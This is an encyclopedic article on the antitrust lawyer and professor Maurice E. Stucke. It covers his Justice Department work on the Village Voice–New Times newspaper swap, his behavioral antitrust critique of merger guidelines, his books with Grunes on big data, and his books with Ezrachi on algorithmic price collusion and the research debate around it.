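# Maurice E. Stucke: career, books and advisory work of an antitrust lawyer and professor

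## Education and work at the Justice Department

Maurice E. Stucke is an American antitrust lawyer and a professor of law at the University of Tennessee. In the 2000s he was a trial attorney in the US Department of Justice's Antitrust Division, which enforces federal antitrust law in civil and criminal cases. Antitrust law, called competition law in most countries, prohibits cartels, monopolization and mergers that harm competition. People now read Stucke mainly for his books on how personal data and pricing software affect competition. The Institute for New Economic Thinking counts his work as part of the New Brandeis school, a movement of the 2010s and 2020s whose members want antitrust law to restrain concentrated private power as well as higher prices. Stucke began criticizing the older approach while he was still at the Department, and he drew much of his evidence from its cases.

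### The law in outline

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade. Almost any contract restrains somebody, so the courts read the law as forbidding only unreasonable restraints. In most cases they weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits, an approach lawyers call the rule of reason. A few kinds of agreement, such as those between competitors to fix prices or divide up territory, are illegal without this weighing. Lawyers call them per se illegal, meaning unlawful by their nature. The government does not have to prove that they affected the market, and defendants cannot justify them with a good business reason.

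Mergers fall under Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914, which forbids a company to buy another if doing so may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. The word "may" is important because the Antitrust Division or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the independent agency that shares the work, normally has to judge a merger before it happens. To do that, it needs some theory of how companies behave.

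From about 1980 the theory came from the Chicago School, which assumes that firms rationally seek profit and judges their conduct mainly by its effect on price and output. Its adherents therefore take a fairly relaxed view of mergers. They reason that cartels should break up, because a member can profit by secretly undercutting the others, and that high prices should attract new sellers. In their view, a merger threatens competition only if it leaves very few sellers and something keeps new ones out.

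### The newspaper swap

Stucke earned a B.A. and a law degree, the latter magna cum laude, from Georgetown University and spent time in private practice, according to Columbia Business School's profile *Maurice Stucke*. Court filings place him in the Antitrust Division's Litigation III Section in Washington by February 2003. In June 2007, Kenneth Davidson's *And the Walls Came Tumbling Down* still described him as an attorney there.

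The best record of his work as a litigator is *United States v. Village Voice Media and NT Media*, which the Department brought in a federal court in Ohio in January 2003. Stucke is listed first among the government lawyers who signed two of the main filings. The defendants were the country's two largest publishers of alternative newsweeklies, which are free local papers funded by advertising. NT Media (New Times) had papers in twelve markets and Village Voice Media had papers in seven. They competed directly only in Cleveland and Los Angeles.

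The Department of Justice alleged in its *Complaint* (2003) that both chains, New Times and Village Voice Media, earned double-digit margins where they had no direct competitor. Competition reduced their margins in Cleveland and Los Angeles, it alleged, where advertisers could get two advertisements for the price of one. The chains discussed a full merger in 2001 but could not agree on who would control it. In the spring of 2002 they discussed one buying the other's Cleveland paper, but neither would leave the city. In July New Times proposed that each close a paper. New Times would shut *New Times Los Angeles*, leaving that city to the larger *LA Weekly*, and Village Voice Media would shut the *Cleveland Free Times*, leaving Cleveland to the *Cleveland Scene*. Because Los Angeles was worth more, Village Voice Media would pay $11 million and receive $2 million, a net payment of $9 million.

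The two companies signed on October 1, 2002, and both papers had closed within two days. Each company promised that for at least ten years it would not publish an alternative weekly in the other's city or let anyone use the closed paper's name there. Each also promised not to sell the closed paper's equipment to former employees who might have tried to revive it. Village Voice Media's finance chief wrote that the transaction "effectively ends the war".

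Prices rose quickly, at least in Cleveland. By October 22, New Times's board had heard that the swap had brought the *Scene* nearly $40,000 a week in extra revenue. After the government's investigation became public, a New Times executive said it might help to be able to say that rates had not gone up. The executive then told the *Scene*'s publisher to raise them indirectly, by ending the discount for advertisers who booked a full year and no longer selling below the published rates. Ten minutes later, the publisher replied that the discounts were already off the rate card.

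The deal was structured as two asset sales with non-compete clauses, which are often lawful. Someone who buys a bakery, for example, may reasonably want the seller to promise not to open another across the street. Courts treat such a promise as "ancillary" to a real sale and judge it under the rule of reason. Stucke and his colleagues devoted much of the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2003), the document that explains a proposed settlement to the public, to why that defence would fail here. By the defendants' own figures, the net assets transferred came to seven percent of the price in Los Angeles and 24 percent in Cleveland, or roughly $1.25 million out of $13 million. The staff, offices, archives and names were not part of the deal, and neither chain gained the means to make a new or better paper. Each had paid the other to stay out of a market, so the Department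 treated the whole arrangement as a division of territory, which is per se illegal.

All of this is the government's account. The companies settled the day the Department sued, so no court tried the facts. Much of the account, however, is based on what executives wrote to each other.

The settlement was a consent decree, a court order whose terms the parties have agreed to. It ended the swap and gave the chains thirty days to sell all the assets used in the two closed papers, including the names and archives, to buyers the Department considered able to compete. If they missed the deadline, a court-appointed trustee would make the sales at the chains' expense. Advertisers who had signed with the surviving papers after October 1 could cancel without penalty. The chains could no longer enforce non-compete clauses against the closed papers' staff, whose experience a buyer would need. For five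 years, the companies also had to give the government thirty days' notice before buying or selling any alternative weekly. The Department did not seek a fine in this civil suit, and it left private parties to sue for three times their losses. California and Ohio filed parallel suits and settlements the same day, according to the Department of Justice's announcement, *Justice Department Reaches Settlement with NT Media, LLC and Village Voice Media* (2003).

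### An outsider's appeal

The thirty-day deadline was meant to make the sales happen quickly, and it caused the only procedural dispute. The Tunney Act, which governs antitrust settlements, gives the public sixty days to comment on a proposed decree before a judge decides whether it serves the public interest, so the sales could be finished before the comment period ended. S.M. Oliva, who had filed a friend-of-the-court brief, objected that this made his right to comment worthless. He also thought the government should never have brought the case. After the judge entered the decree in June 2003, Oliva asked to join the suit so that he could appeal.

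Stucke signed the Department of Justice's reply, *United States's Memorandum in Opposition to Oliva's Motion to Intervene* (2003). Most of it concerns standing, the constitutional rule that a person who goes to federal court must have suffered a concrete injury that the other side caused and the court can put right. Oliva complained about procedure, and the government lawyers answered with an example from the Supreme Court. Someone who lives beside the site of a planned dam may sue over a missing environmental study, because the study protects that person's home, but someone who lives far away may not. Nothing in Oliva's filings suggested that he read or advertised in a weekly in Cleveland or Los Angeles. An appeal could not help him either, since he was not asking the court to reverse the sales and had conceded that reversing them would hurt the buyers.

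The government had a decent practical answer on the timing, which was that buyers were already publishing in both cities and that companies settling merger cases routinely close their deals before the comment period ends. Its formal answer was weaker. It said that the judge could still have rejected the decree and that the defendants had sold at their own risk. That is true, but a judge who reviews a sale after the new owner has started printing has less freedom than the statute seems to provide.

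Oliva also complained that the Department had never defined a relevant market, the set of products and places within which an antitrust court usually measures a firm's power. The Department replied in its brief that dividing territory is per se illegal, so it did not need to allege a market or show that newcomers would find it hard to enter. This is standard law, and it means that the record of a cartel case may contain little about the structure of the industry, which matters for the use Stucke later made of such cases.

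### Two articles from inside the Department

Finally, Oliva argued that the decree infringed the defendants' First Amendment right to free speech. The government answered that the defendants had supported the decree and that Oliva did not represent them. Stucke had already written about antitrust and the press. In 2001 he and Allen Grunes, later his law partner and co-author, published *Antitrust and the Marketplace of Ideas*, an article on mergers between media companies. They warned that a media merger can leave the public with fewer independent sources of news and opinion, as well as cost advertisers money, and that a review confined to advertising rates will miss the harm to the public.

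The newsweekly case shows why this is awkward for an approach centred on price. Readers of a free paper pay nothing before or after a merger, so they can lose only quality or variety. Assessing that loss risks having government lawyers grade opinions, a problem Stucke and his Department of Justice colleagues handled fairly well in the impact statement by citing facts that can be observed without taking sides. Each Cleveland paper added features and investigative reporting when the other did, and *New Times Los Angeles* had won more than thirty awards from the local press club. They mentioned the papers' differing viewpoints only as something readers had and would lose. The method suits a case in which a paper closes altogether, but it would be harder to apply to a merger that leaves both titles running under one owner.

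The second article, *Behavioral Economists at the Gate* (Stucke, 2007), challenged the theory itself by comparing the assumptions behind the government's Merger Guidelines with the record of the cartels the Department had caught. William Baxter developed the Guidelines, the published rules by which the agencies decide which mergers to challenge, as head of the Antitrust Division in the early 1980s, following the Chicago School. Stucke chose them because they state their assumptions openly enough for anyone to check. Huffman (2019), a law professor in the same field, traces behavioral antitrust, the use of behavioral economics in antitrust analysis, to work by Avishalom Tor in 2002 and Stucke in 2005.

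Behavioral economics studies how people actually choose, usually by experiment. In one well-known game, one player proposes how to split $100, and neither player gets anything if the second refuses. A purely self-interested second player would accept $1. Real players generally reject such low offers, and most proposers, apparently expecting this, offer between $25 and $50. Such experiments suggest that people care about fair treatment and will give up money to punish unfairness. Davidson explains that cartel members may likewise come to see one another as "us" and keep their agreement when Chicago theory predicts they will cheat. Stucke quoted a remark secretly recorded at a meeting of the cartel in lysine, an animal-feed additive: "Our competitors are our friends. Our customers are the enemy."

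The cartel record is the stronger half of the argument. The Guidelines treat collusion as a danger mainly in concentrated markets, and the agencies' merger challenges overwhelmingly involve four firms or fewer. Yet in the cartel cases Stucke cites, the mean number of firms was 33.6 where a trade association had helped and 8.3 in price-fixing cartels without one. The agencies measure concentration with the HHI, the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. Eight equal firms score 1,250 (8 × 12.5²), and thirty-three score about 300. In 2007 the Guidelines classed a market as highly concentrated only above 1,800.

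Other assumptions also conflicted with the evidence. Cartels had flourished in trades that look easy to enter, including chain-link fencing, steel pails and turtles. Several lasted more than ten years, and one lasted seventeen. The lysine cartel sold to Tyson Foods and ConAgra, although big customers are supposed to detect and defeat collusion. Firms that gained market power often kept their list prices and cut discounts, advertising or research instead, much as New Times had done in Cleveland.

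Convicted cartels can disprove general claims about collusion, but they are of limited use in judging mergers. If eight firms in a trade that was easy to enter kept an agreement going for a decade, then collusion doesn't require high concentration or high entry barriers. Reviewing a merger requires estimating how likely firms are to collude in a market with a given number of competitors. The case files give something close to the reverse, the number of competitors in a typical cartel that got caught. If, to use invented numbers, firms collude in 10 of 1,000 eight-firm markets and 5 of 20 three-firm markets, the average cartel has more than six members, although the risk of collusion is 1% in eight-firm markets and 25% in three-firm markets.

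The sample probably leans toward large groups as well. A conspiracy of thirty firms needs meetings and paperwork, and any member may talk. Two or three firms may need no agreement, because they can keep prices high by watching and responding to one another. Section 1 covers only agreements, so firms that engage in this tacit collusion will not appear among the convictions. The figures also have the gap that the Oliva brief exposed. Thirty-three members of a state trade association might amount to three rivals in each town, and a prosecutor with a per se case doesn't need to find out. The figures are therefore a good reason to stop approving mergers in eight-firm markets as obviously harmless, but they do not show how many of those mergers to block.

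Stucke seems to have accepted something like this, because he recommended more research. He wanted the agencies to follow up every merger in which they had issued a "second request", a demand for detailed information made when a deal worries them. Davidson, a senior fellow at the American Antitrust Institute who had worked at the FTC for years, had called the article a landmark and its critique "a tour de force", but he found this recommendation "underwhelming". Second requests go mostly to mergers in markets with two to four competitors, so the study would miss the industries with many firms that Stucke had just shown to be prone to collusion. It would also be slow, and companies would resist it. In the 1970s Congress lost patience with an FTC programme that made firms report costs and profits for each product. Davidson preferred to start with pilot surveys of a few industries, or with mergers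 in industries of about eight firms.

Davidson also wanted to go much further and consider banning mergers unless the parties could prove that theirs met a specified exception. He wrote from a sympathetic institute. Stucke later told an interviewer, in Competition Policy International's *UT Antitrust Professor Joins Open Markets Institute Board*, that it had seemed to be trying to preserve robust enforcement at a time of retrenchment. Davidson's criticism of the study's design is hard to answer. His own proposal also assumes that most mergers bring no gain in efficiency, and the cartel cases provide no evidence about that.

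*The Empty Promise of Behavioral Antitrust* (Devlin and Jacobs, 2014) was a later, more hostile objection to the whole movement, and it defended the existing rules as coherent and simple to apply. Devlin and Jacobs argued that psychologists have catalogued so many biases that an analyst who picks among them can reach any result, while if the biases cancel out, behavior returns to the rational average and nothing has changed. This argument has force against using loyalty or fairness to predict what a particular merger will do, but much less against the cartel record, since a cartel that lasted seventeen years counts against the prediction that cartels collapse, whatever the reason its members stayed loyal.

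## Teaching at Tennessee and practising law with Allen Grunes

Stucke left the Antitrust Division for the University of Tennessee College of Law some time after June 2007. His subjects there have included antitrust, privacy, evidence, business torts, and law and economics, according to a biography from Competition Policy International. His first named chair was the Douglas A. Blaze professorship. ProMarket's biography, *Maurice E. Stucke*, mentions his 2022-2023 FTC post and still gives him that title, so he probably moved to his present chair after that. The present chair's name is probably spelled "Lindsay Young", as on another Tennessee professor's bepress page, though Columbia Business School spells it "Lindsey".

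He spent 2010-2011 in Beijing on a Fulbright grant, teaching at the China University of Political Science and Law, and was a senior fellow at the University of Melbourne in 2012. In 2015 and 2017 he visited Oxford, where his later co-author Ariel Ezrachi teaches. His prizes include the Jerry S. Cohen award, for *Behavioral Economists at the Gate*, and a 2016 Antitrust Writing Award from the journal *Concurrences* and George Washington University.

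### Happiness as a goal

Stucke had questioned the Chicago School's assumptions about how firms behave while at the Department, and as a professor he also questioned its goal. American courts and agencies say that antitrust exists to protect "consumer welfare", and in practice they look mostly at prices and output. In *Should Competition Policy Promote Happiness?*, Stucke (2013) examined that goal using happiness economics, a field whose researchers typically ask people how satisfied they are with their lives and study what is associated with greater satisfaction. He reasoned that if competition policy is supposed to make people better off, officials should know what does so. He read the research to mean that a rich, post-industrial country would gain more well-being from a policy that promoted economic, social and democratic values than from one that pursued a narrow idea of consumer welfare.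 PYMNTS, a trade news site, quoted him as saying that antitrust can offer more than "the mindless pursuit of accumulating cheap products".

The main objection is that no court could apply such a goal. For example, a merger of two breweries might make beer 2% cheaper but close the largest employer in a small town. A judge who considers only consumers has to estimate the price of beer, which is already hard. A judge who considers well-being must also weigh the drinkers' savings against the town's loss, and the law provides no way to compare them. Two judges could agree on every fact and still decide the case differently, and the breweries could not know in advance whether their merger was lawful.

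Wright et al. (2019) made a broader version of this complaint against the New Brandeis movement, which they called "Hipster Antitrust". They argued that the movement would discard economic method altogether, including the work of economists who reject the Chicago School's conclusions and want more enforcement. They cited Stucke's later writing with Ezrachi but criticised the movement as a whole.

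One reply is that the existing goal is also vague. Stucke and Grunes later pointed to a 2013 symposium where even supporters of an economic goal disagreed about whether to count only consumers' welfare or everybody's, and about whether the choice matters. In a paper for a 2022 symposium at the University of Utah, Glick et al. went further, proposing to abandon the consumer welfare standard, partly because its users treat a transfer of money from one group to another as neutral.

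These replies weaken the old standard but give judges nothing to replace it with. Stucke conceded in 2013 that the happiness literature offers no framework for routine cases. The research seems more useful earlier, when legislators write rules or agencies decide which industries to watch. For instance, a judge can enforce the per se rule against dividing territory without measuring anyone's welfare, whatever Congress hoped the rule would achieve.

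### The practice with Grunes

Allen Grunes spent more than a decade in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, where he led investigations of radio, television, newspaper and film companies, according to the American Antitrust Institute's *Allen Grunes*. He and Stucke joined GeyerGorey, a law firm that former Department lawyers set up in 2012 after the Division closed some of its offices. PYMNTS reported that nine of the firm's ten lawyers came from the Department.

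By May 2015 Stucke and Grunes had formed their own firm, the Konkurrenz Group, named after the German word for competition. Its clients were small businesses, Fortune 500 companies, consumer groups and labor organizations, according to *Allen Grunes Returns to Brownstein as Antitrust Shareholder* (2020), Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck's announcement that Grunes had rejoined the larger firm that January. The announcement does not name any clients or cases.

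Biographies differ on Stucke's role at the firm. He and Grunes called themselves its co-founders in 2015. Bookpath, a Greek bookseller, lists Stucke as the founder, which leaves out Grunes. Everand, an e-book service, lists him as "of counsel", a title for a lawyer who has a continuing tie to a firm without being a partner. A professor could well help to found a firm and then work for it part-time, so "co-founder" and "of counsel" are compatible. Stucke and Grunes also called themselves co-founders of a Data Competition Institute, but neither their 2015 note nor Everand's biography mentions anything the institute published or did.

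### How data can entrench a firm

The partnership's main product was a book, *Big Data and Competition Policy* (2016). Stucke and Grunes had already set out the core of its argument in a short article, *Debunking the Myths over Big Data and Antitrust* (2015). They began with what economists call a network effect, in which a product such as the telephone becomes more useful as more people own one. They argued that a similar effect works through data in some online businesses, even when users don't want to contact each other.

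Their best example is Waze, a navigation app that Google bought in 2013. Waze gets traffic data from its users' phones, so having more users improves its directions, which attracts still more users. The UK's Office of Fair Trading accepted this account when it reviewed the purchase. It also found that Waze had too little data in Britain to be much of a competitor there. A small firm like this struggles to grow because it needs data from many drivers to give directions good enough to attract them.

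Scale is one source of the effect and scope is another, since a company that combines someone's searches, location and email learns things that none of them would reveal alone. The effect can also cross from one group of customers to another. Better data about users lets a company sell better-targeted advertising, and the revenue can pay for improvements to the free service, which bring in more users.

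How much this protects a leading firm depends on how quickly extra data stops being useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search engine needs 100 clicks to learn which result best answers a query. If the leader receives a common query 10,000 times a day and a rival receives it 1,000 times, the leader's tenfold lead is trivial because both learn the answer within a day. If the leader receives a rare query 100 times a month and the rival 10 times, the same lead is serious because the rival needs ten months to learn what the leader learns in one, and by then the best answer may have changed.

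Stucke and Grunes wrote in their article that some data-driven industries have network effects and that entry barriers online are neither always low nor always high. In *Antitrust Dystopia and Antitrust Nostalgia*, Manne and Auer (2021) cite the article as an example of the claim that such effects "inevitably" lead to concentrated markets, but Stucke and Grunes made no claim that strong in it.

A company with a data advantage also has reasons to protect it. It may sign exclusive contracts that keep data from rivals, or make it hard for users to take their data elsewhere. Stucke and Grunes cited a leaked FTC staff report from 2012, which alleged that Google's contracts had denied Microsoft the scale it needed in search. The report is weak evidence by itself, because only the even-numbered pages became public, as Stucke and Grunes acknowledged, and the commissioners closed the search investigation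 without suing.

Stucke and Grunes also worried about "nowcasting", the use of fresh data to see what is happening before others do. A dominant firm that sees what millions of people search for may notice a promising start-up long before regulators have heard of it. The two compared this to a private radar system. The firm can buy the start-up while it is still tiny, and an agency reviewing the purchase will find little evidence that competition has suffered.

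### When the price is zero

Even an agency that notices the purchase may lack a way to analyse it. To decide which products compete, investigators usually imagine that one company controls a group of products and raises the price slightly, often by 5%. If the increase would lose too many customers to be profitable, they add the products those customers would switch to and repeat the test. This test doesn't work for a free service, because 5% of zero is zero. Concentration measures have a similar problem when analysts calculate market shares from sales. *Big Data and the Non-Horizontal Merger Guidelines*, an article in the *California Law Review*, mentions a proposal by the law professor Tim Wu to calculate shares from the time people spend on each service instead.

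Stucke and Grunes replied that people pay for free services with personal data, often without knowing how much they are handing over. *The Big Tech Antitrust Paradox* (Makridis and Thayer, 2024) also treats the arrangement as an exchange. The comparison with money is imperfect because someone who reveals a birthday to one website can still reveal it to another, while a spent dollar is gone. The user instead gives up control over who knows the birthday and what they do with it.

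This is why Stucke and Grunes treated privacy as part of a product's quality. Companies can compete on how little data they collect as well as on price. If Google bought DuckDuckGo, a search engine that offers users more privacy, search would still be free, but people who cared about privacy would lose a good option. Stucke and Grunes argued that the agencies had ignored this kind of loss before. When a 1996 law set off a wave of radio mergers, the Justice Department's settlements addressed the price of advertising but not what listeners heard.

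Stucke and Grunes argue that privacy is a competition issue only when a merger or a monopolist's conduct removes the pressure to offer it. Some critics say privacy belongs to privacy law, and often it does. Stucke and Grunes gave the example of a landlord who secretly records a tenant's bedroom, which is a serious wrong but has nothing to do with competition.

Measuring a loss of privacy is the harder problem. Investigators could test for a small fall in quality instead of the 5% price rise, but nobody knows what a 5% fall in privacy would be. Stucke and Grunes admitted that the agencies' tools would work only in an egregious case, with compelling evidence that two companies competed on privacy and that the merger was meant to end that competition.

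It is also unclear how much privacy people want. Most accept the terms of free services, which a sceptic can take as proof that they are content. Stucke and Grunes replied that such choices are informative only if people understand what they are agreeing to and have real alternatives. They cited a Pew survey in which 91% of American adults agreed that consumers had lost control of their personal information. That is good evidence of unease, but Pew did not ask in that question what people would pay, or which features they would give up, to regain control.

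### Facebook and WhatsApp

Facebook's 2014 purchase of WhatsApp, a messaging service that carried no advertising, tested these ideas. The European Commission approved the deal after a review that treated data mainly as an input to advertising. Tucker and Wellford (2014) recount in *Big Mistakes Regarding Big Data* that the Commission declined to define a market for data because neither company sold any. The Commission also found that Google, Apple, Amazon and many others collected user data, so Facebook would not control much of the data useful to advertisers.

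Stucke and Grunes thought this overlooked what mattered most to users, which was that the merger could reduce the range of privacy protection on offer, however much data other advertisers had. The Commission left concerns about Facebook's growing store of data to data protection law, which regulates how a company handles information but does not provide users with a competitor that has a different privacy policy.

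Later events partly support Stucke and Grunes. In August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it would begin sharing users' phone numbers with Facebook. In May 2017 the Commission fined Facebook €110 million for claiming during the merger review that it could not reliably match accounts on the two services. But the Commission added that accurate information would not have changed its decision, because it had also considered the possibility that accounts could be matched. ITIF (2017), a technology policy think tank, reviewed several mergers between data-rich companies and concluded that ordinary merger review had reached the right results. Whether that is true of WhatsApp depends on which harms one counts. Users lost some privacy, as Stucke and Grunes had feared, though nobody can know whether an independent WhatsApp would have preserved it.

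### Is data a barrier to entry?

Darren Tucker and Hill Wellford, two Washington antitrust lawyers, published their article in *The Antitrust Source* in December 2014. They disclosed that they represented Google on related matters and said nobody had funded the article. Grunes and Stucke (2015) replied in the same journal the following April with *No Mistake About It*.

Tucker and Wellford argued that data is cheap, plentiful and soon out of date. Basic demographic facts about a person sold for about $0.0005, and a detailed profile usually for less than a dollar. Data is also "non-rivalrous", so one company's use of it does not use it up. If one advertising network learns that a phone's owner lives in Connecticut and has a dog, a dozen others can learn the same. A new company does not need as much data as an established one, just as it does not need as many workers, and it can collect its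 own once it has users. Google overtook Yahoo, and Facebook overtook MySpace, although the older firms had far more data at the time.

Stucke and Grunes suggested asking anyone who calls data cheap and unimportant whether they would license their own to a competitor, and at what price. They also cited the merger of TomTom, a maker of navigation devices, with the digital map company Tele Atlas. TomTom told the European Commission that Google or Microsoft could easily upgrade their maps to navigation quality with their users' help. The Commission disagreed because the work would be slow and expensive even for Google or Microsoft.

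Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "data" for different things. A data broker can sell the fact that someone owns a dog. It is much less likely to have a record of which result millions of people clicked after typing a particular query, because the search engine collects that itself and has no reason to share it. Data can therefore be non-rivalrous and still be exclusive. If data loses its value within months, an old stockpile gives the leading firm little protection, but a newcomer cannot catch up by buying one. It needs a constant stream of users, which the leading firm already has.

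The historical examples are better evidence. They prove that a lead in data is not enough to keep a market, though not that it never helps. Stucke and Grunes pointed to Microsoft, which had reportedly put more than $4.5 billion into its search engine, Bing, by 2010 but remained far behind Google. Bing may have had other weaknesses, so the example does not prove that Google's lead in data kept it ahead.

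By 2020 Stucke and Grunes's side was winning the policy debate. Krzepicki, Wright and Yun complained in *The Impulse to Condemn the Strange* that people now treated it as "almost a foregone conclusion" that data was a barrier to entry. They wanted antitrust lawyers to analyse data with older concepts such as economies of scale and learning by doing. This is sensible advice, and applying it to search leads to a conclusion close to Stucke and Grunes's original position.

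Tucker and Wellford had written that, to their knowledge, no court or antitrust agency had ever found user data to be a barrier to entry for an online service. That changed in August 2024, when a federal judge in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search and counted its advantage in user data among the obstacles facing rivals. Social media has gone more the way Tucker and Wellford expected, since Facebook's enormous store of personal data did not keep TikTok out. In November 2025 another judge in the same court rejected the FTC's case over Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, largely because TikTok and YouTube had become serious competitors.

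Tucker and Wellford's practical warnings have also held up well. They asked who would receive the data if a court ordered a dominant firm to share it, how far back the duty would reach and how long it would last. The judge in the search case had to work through questions like these in September 2025, when he ordered Google to give qualified competitors some of its data on how people use its search engine.

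## Books on algorithms, competition and privacy

While writing about data with Grunes, Stucke also worked with Ariel Ezrachi, who holds the Slaughter and May chair in competition law at Oxford and directs the university's Centre for Competition Law and Policy. Their first joint paper, a draft of *Artificial Intelligence & Collusion* (Ezrachi and Stucke, 2015), appeared online in April 2015, the year Stucke first visited Oxford. They developed it into a book, *Virtual Competition* (Ezrachi and Stucke, 2016), and a law review published the finished article a year later (Ezrachi and Stucke, 2017). Ezrachi and Stucke pointed out that sellers can compare prices online faster than shoppers can. Most people then saw the web as good for shoppers because it made comparing sellers so easy, as Price (2016) noted in *The Web Taketh Away*, a review of the book for the Richmond Fed.

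### Four scenarios

Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements, so Ezrachi and Stucke classified the ways software can raise prices by how much agreement each involves.

In the messenger scenario, people agree to fix prices and use software to carry out the plan. In 2015, the Justice Department charged David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon Marketplace, for agreeing with competitors to adopt pricing programs that would move their prices together. Such an agreement is per se illegal even if the software fails. A cartel that leaves the monitoring to software needs fewer meetings, however, and may be harder to catch.

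In the hub-and-spoke scenario, competitors hand their pricing to the same outside company, the hub. Courts normally judge each competitor's contract with the hub under the rule of reason, since it is a contract between a business and its supplier. The arrangement is per se illegal only if the competitors, the spokes, also have an understanding with one another. Ezrachi and Stucke's example was Uber, which sets fares for drivers who might otherwise compete.

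An understanding of this kind may have no identifiable start. Stucke (2023), in *Written Testimony of Maurice E. Stucke*, gave a Senate subcommittee the example of hotels on the Las Vegas Strip. The first hotel to buy a pricing program can't be colluding through it, because no competitor uses it yet. The second and third may buy it because it works well. The vendor then has more data and a better product, so more hotels join, until one program sets most of the prices on the Strip. It is hard to say when this became a conspiracy, or whether the early customers are liable for what the later ones did. Plaintiffs have a better case if the hotels supply confidential data, since a company would not normally give its secrets to a vendor that could use them to help competitors undercut it.

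RealPage, which sells rent-setting software to landlords, is the best-known case. Stucke told the senators that property managers using the software had seen occupancy fall from 97% to 95% while revenue rose 3-4%. If all the revenue was rent, rents must have risen roughly 5-6%. That is what one would expect from landlords with market power, but the figures include no comparison with other landlords in the same cities.

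Using the same pricing software as a competitor is not in itself illegal under US law. In August 2025, a federal appeals court held that Las Vegas hotels had not restrained trade by licensing the same program. The Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024 and announced a settlement in November 2025 that bars the company from using competitors' current non-public data to recommend rents.

In the predictable agent scenario, which has no hub, each company programs its own software to follow price increases and punish cuts, expecting its competitors to do the same. Section 1 does not cover this because the companies have made no agreement. The FTC can challenge "unfair" methods of competition without proving an agreement, but in the 1980s the courts rejected its attempts to use that power against parallel pricing. One court required evidence of an anticompetitive purpose or the absence of any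 legitimate business reason. Ezrachi and Stucke thought careless emails might provide evidence of such a purpose. Their example was Athena Capital Research, a trading firm whose employees named their market-moving algorithm "Gravy" and wrote about "owning the game". The firm paid the securities regulator $1 million. Ezrachi and Stucke conceded that other companies could learn from the case to write more guarded emails.

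The last scenario, which they called the Digital Eye, removes intent as well. A company tells a self-learning program to maximize profit, and the program learns by trial and error that high prices are profitable. The company may not have expected this or even know about it. Ezrachi and Stucke marked liability here as "unclear". Brambilla (2025), in *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, uses the same scenario to argue that European law has a gap. By contrast, Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, argues that US courts could treat such pricing as a tacit agreement when it depends on an inefficient mechanism that they could practicably remove.

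### Why a fast answer discourages price cuts

Suppose two sellers each earn $500 a week at a high price. If one cuts its price, it earns $800 a week until the other responds, and then each earns $400. The cut brings in an extra $300 a week at first, then costs $100 a week. If the competitor takes four weeks to respond, the discounter gains $1,200 and takes another twelve weeks to lose it, so a manager with a quarterly bonus might well cut the price.

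If the competitor's software responds within a minute, the seller gains about three cents and loses it three minutes later. If the software matches instantly, the seller never gets the $800 and chooses only between $500 and $400.

Honest shopkeepers also match a competitor's lower price, which is one reason it is legal. The illustration starts with both sellers already charging the high price but doesn't explain how they got there without talking.

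### The sceptics and the reply

In laboratory markets with more than two firms, people usually need to communicate to keep prices high. In *Algorithms, Machine Learning, and Collusion* (2018), Schwalbe concluded that lawyers had made algorithmic collusion sound far too easy and that it was not a particularly relevant concern at the time.

Ittoo and Petit, in *Algorithmic Pricing Agents and Tacit Collusion*, raised a technical problem with Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different actions, keeps a running score of how well each one does, and comes to prefer the best. The mathematical guarantee that it will find the best action assumes a stable environment, but a competitor that is learning at the same time keeps changing it. They also found the real-world evidence thin. Ezrachi and Stucke had cited petrol markets in Germany, Chile and Australia, where governments had made stations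 post prices online. Conditions there already favoured tacit collusion, and people were still involved in setting the prices. Ittoo and Petit added that air fares had fallen for decades despite the airlines' heavy use of algorithms. This point is weak, since fares can fall and still be higher than they would be under competition.

In *Sustainable and Unchallenged Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, Ezrachi and Stucke (2020) replied partly by limiting their claim to concentrated markets with similar products and visible prices, where sellers can retaliate quickly and neither large buyers nor new competitors can disrupt the collusion. They also showed that the technology was in use. In a European Commission inquiry, about half of online retailers said they tracked competitors' prices, and two-thirds of those used software to do it. One vendor advertised that its product could "put an end to price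 wars before they even begin".

They also cited court rulings. American and European judges accept that tacit collusion happens in concentrated markets, so they won't infer an agreement from parallel prices alone. In a 2015 case about text-message charges, Judge Richard Posner wrote that the phone companies might each have decided independently that a higher price was in their interest, although as a scholar he had once thought such pricing unlikely to last without explicit communication.

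The case law shows what judges presume, but not how often firms collude without communicating. A court can dismiss a case for lack of proof without finding that the firms never talked, and Ezrachi and Stucke admitted that the case law might be wrong. Their reply does answer some critics, who said existing law would suffice because colluding firms would have to communicate and enforcers could catch them. That argument offers little reassurance if courts begin by assuming that the firms had no need to communicate.

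### What the evidence shows

In *Algorithmic Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues called the problem real, citing their own simulation. They had two Q-learning programs repeatedly set prices in competition with each other. The programs could not communicate and were not told to collude, yet they settled on prices well above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and then both raised their prices back up.

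The simulation shows that such programs can learn to keep prices high, but under conditions very different from those in a real shop. The programs needed about a million rounds, according to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026). At one price change an hour, that is about 114 years. A company could train its program in a simulator first, but this may not work. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026), coordination fell by 80% when the researchers paired programs that had trained in separate runs. A survey, *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), reports little evidence that companies widely use Q-learning to set prices.

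*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* also casts doubt on the explanation. In 92% of pairs, a one-round price cut lost money, as the original researchers had found. But the best possible departure from the high price, which the programs never found, would have raised profits by 17.5% on average. Customers pay the same either way, but the sellers in the illustration above hold back because cutting prices is unprofitable, whereas here a profitable cut was available. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) warns that a regulator who looks for punishment as the mark of collusion could miss such cases.

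The best evidence from a real market is a study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu. Germany makes stations report their prices, which gave the researchers detailed data. Clark and Ershov (2023) point out in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that this reporting also lets pricing software monitor competitors perfectly. The researchers could not see which stations had bought software, so they inferred it from abrupt changes in how a station set prices. Margins rose only at stations with local competitors, and in markets with two stations, only if both had adopted the software. The 2020 working paper put the increase at about 9% on average and 28% in two-station markets where both had adopted it.

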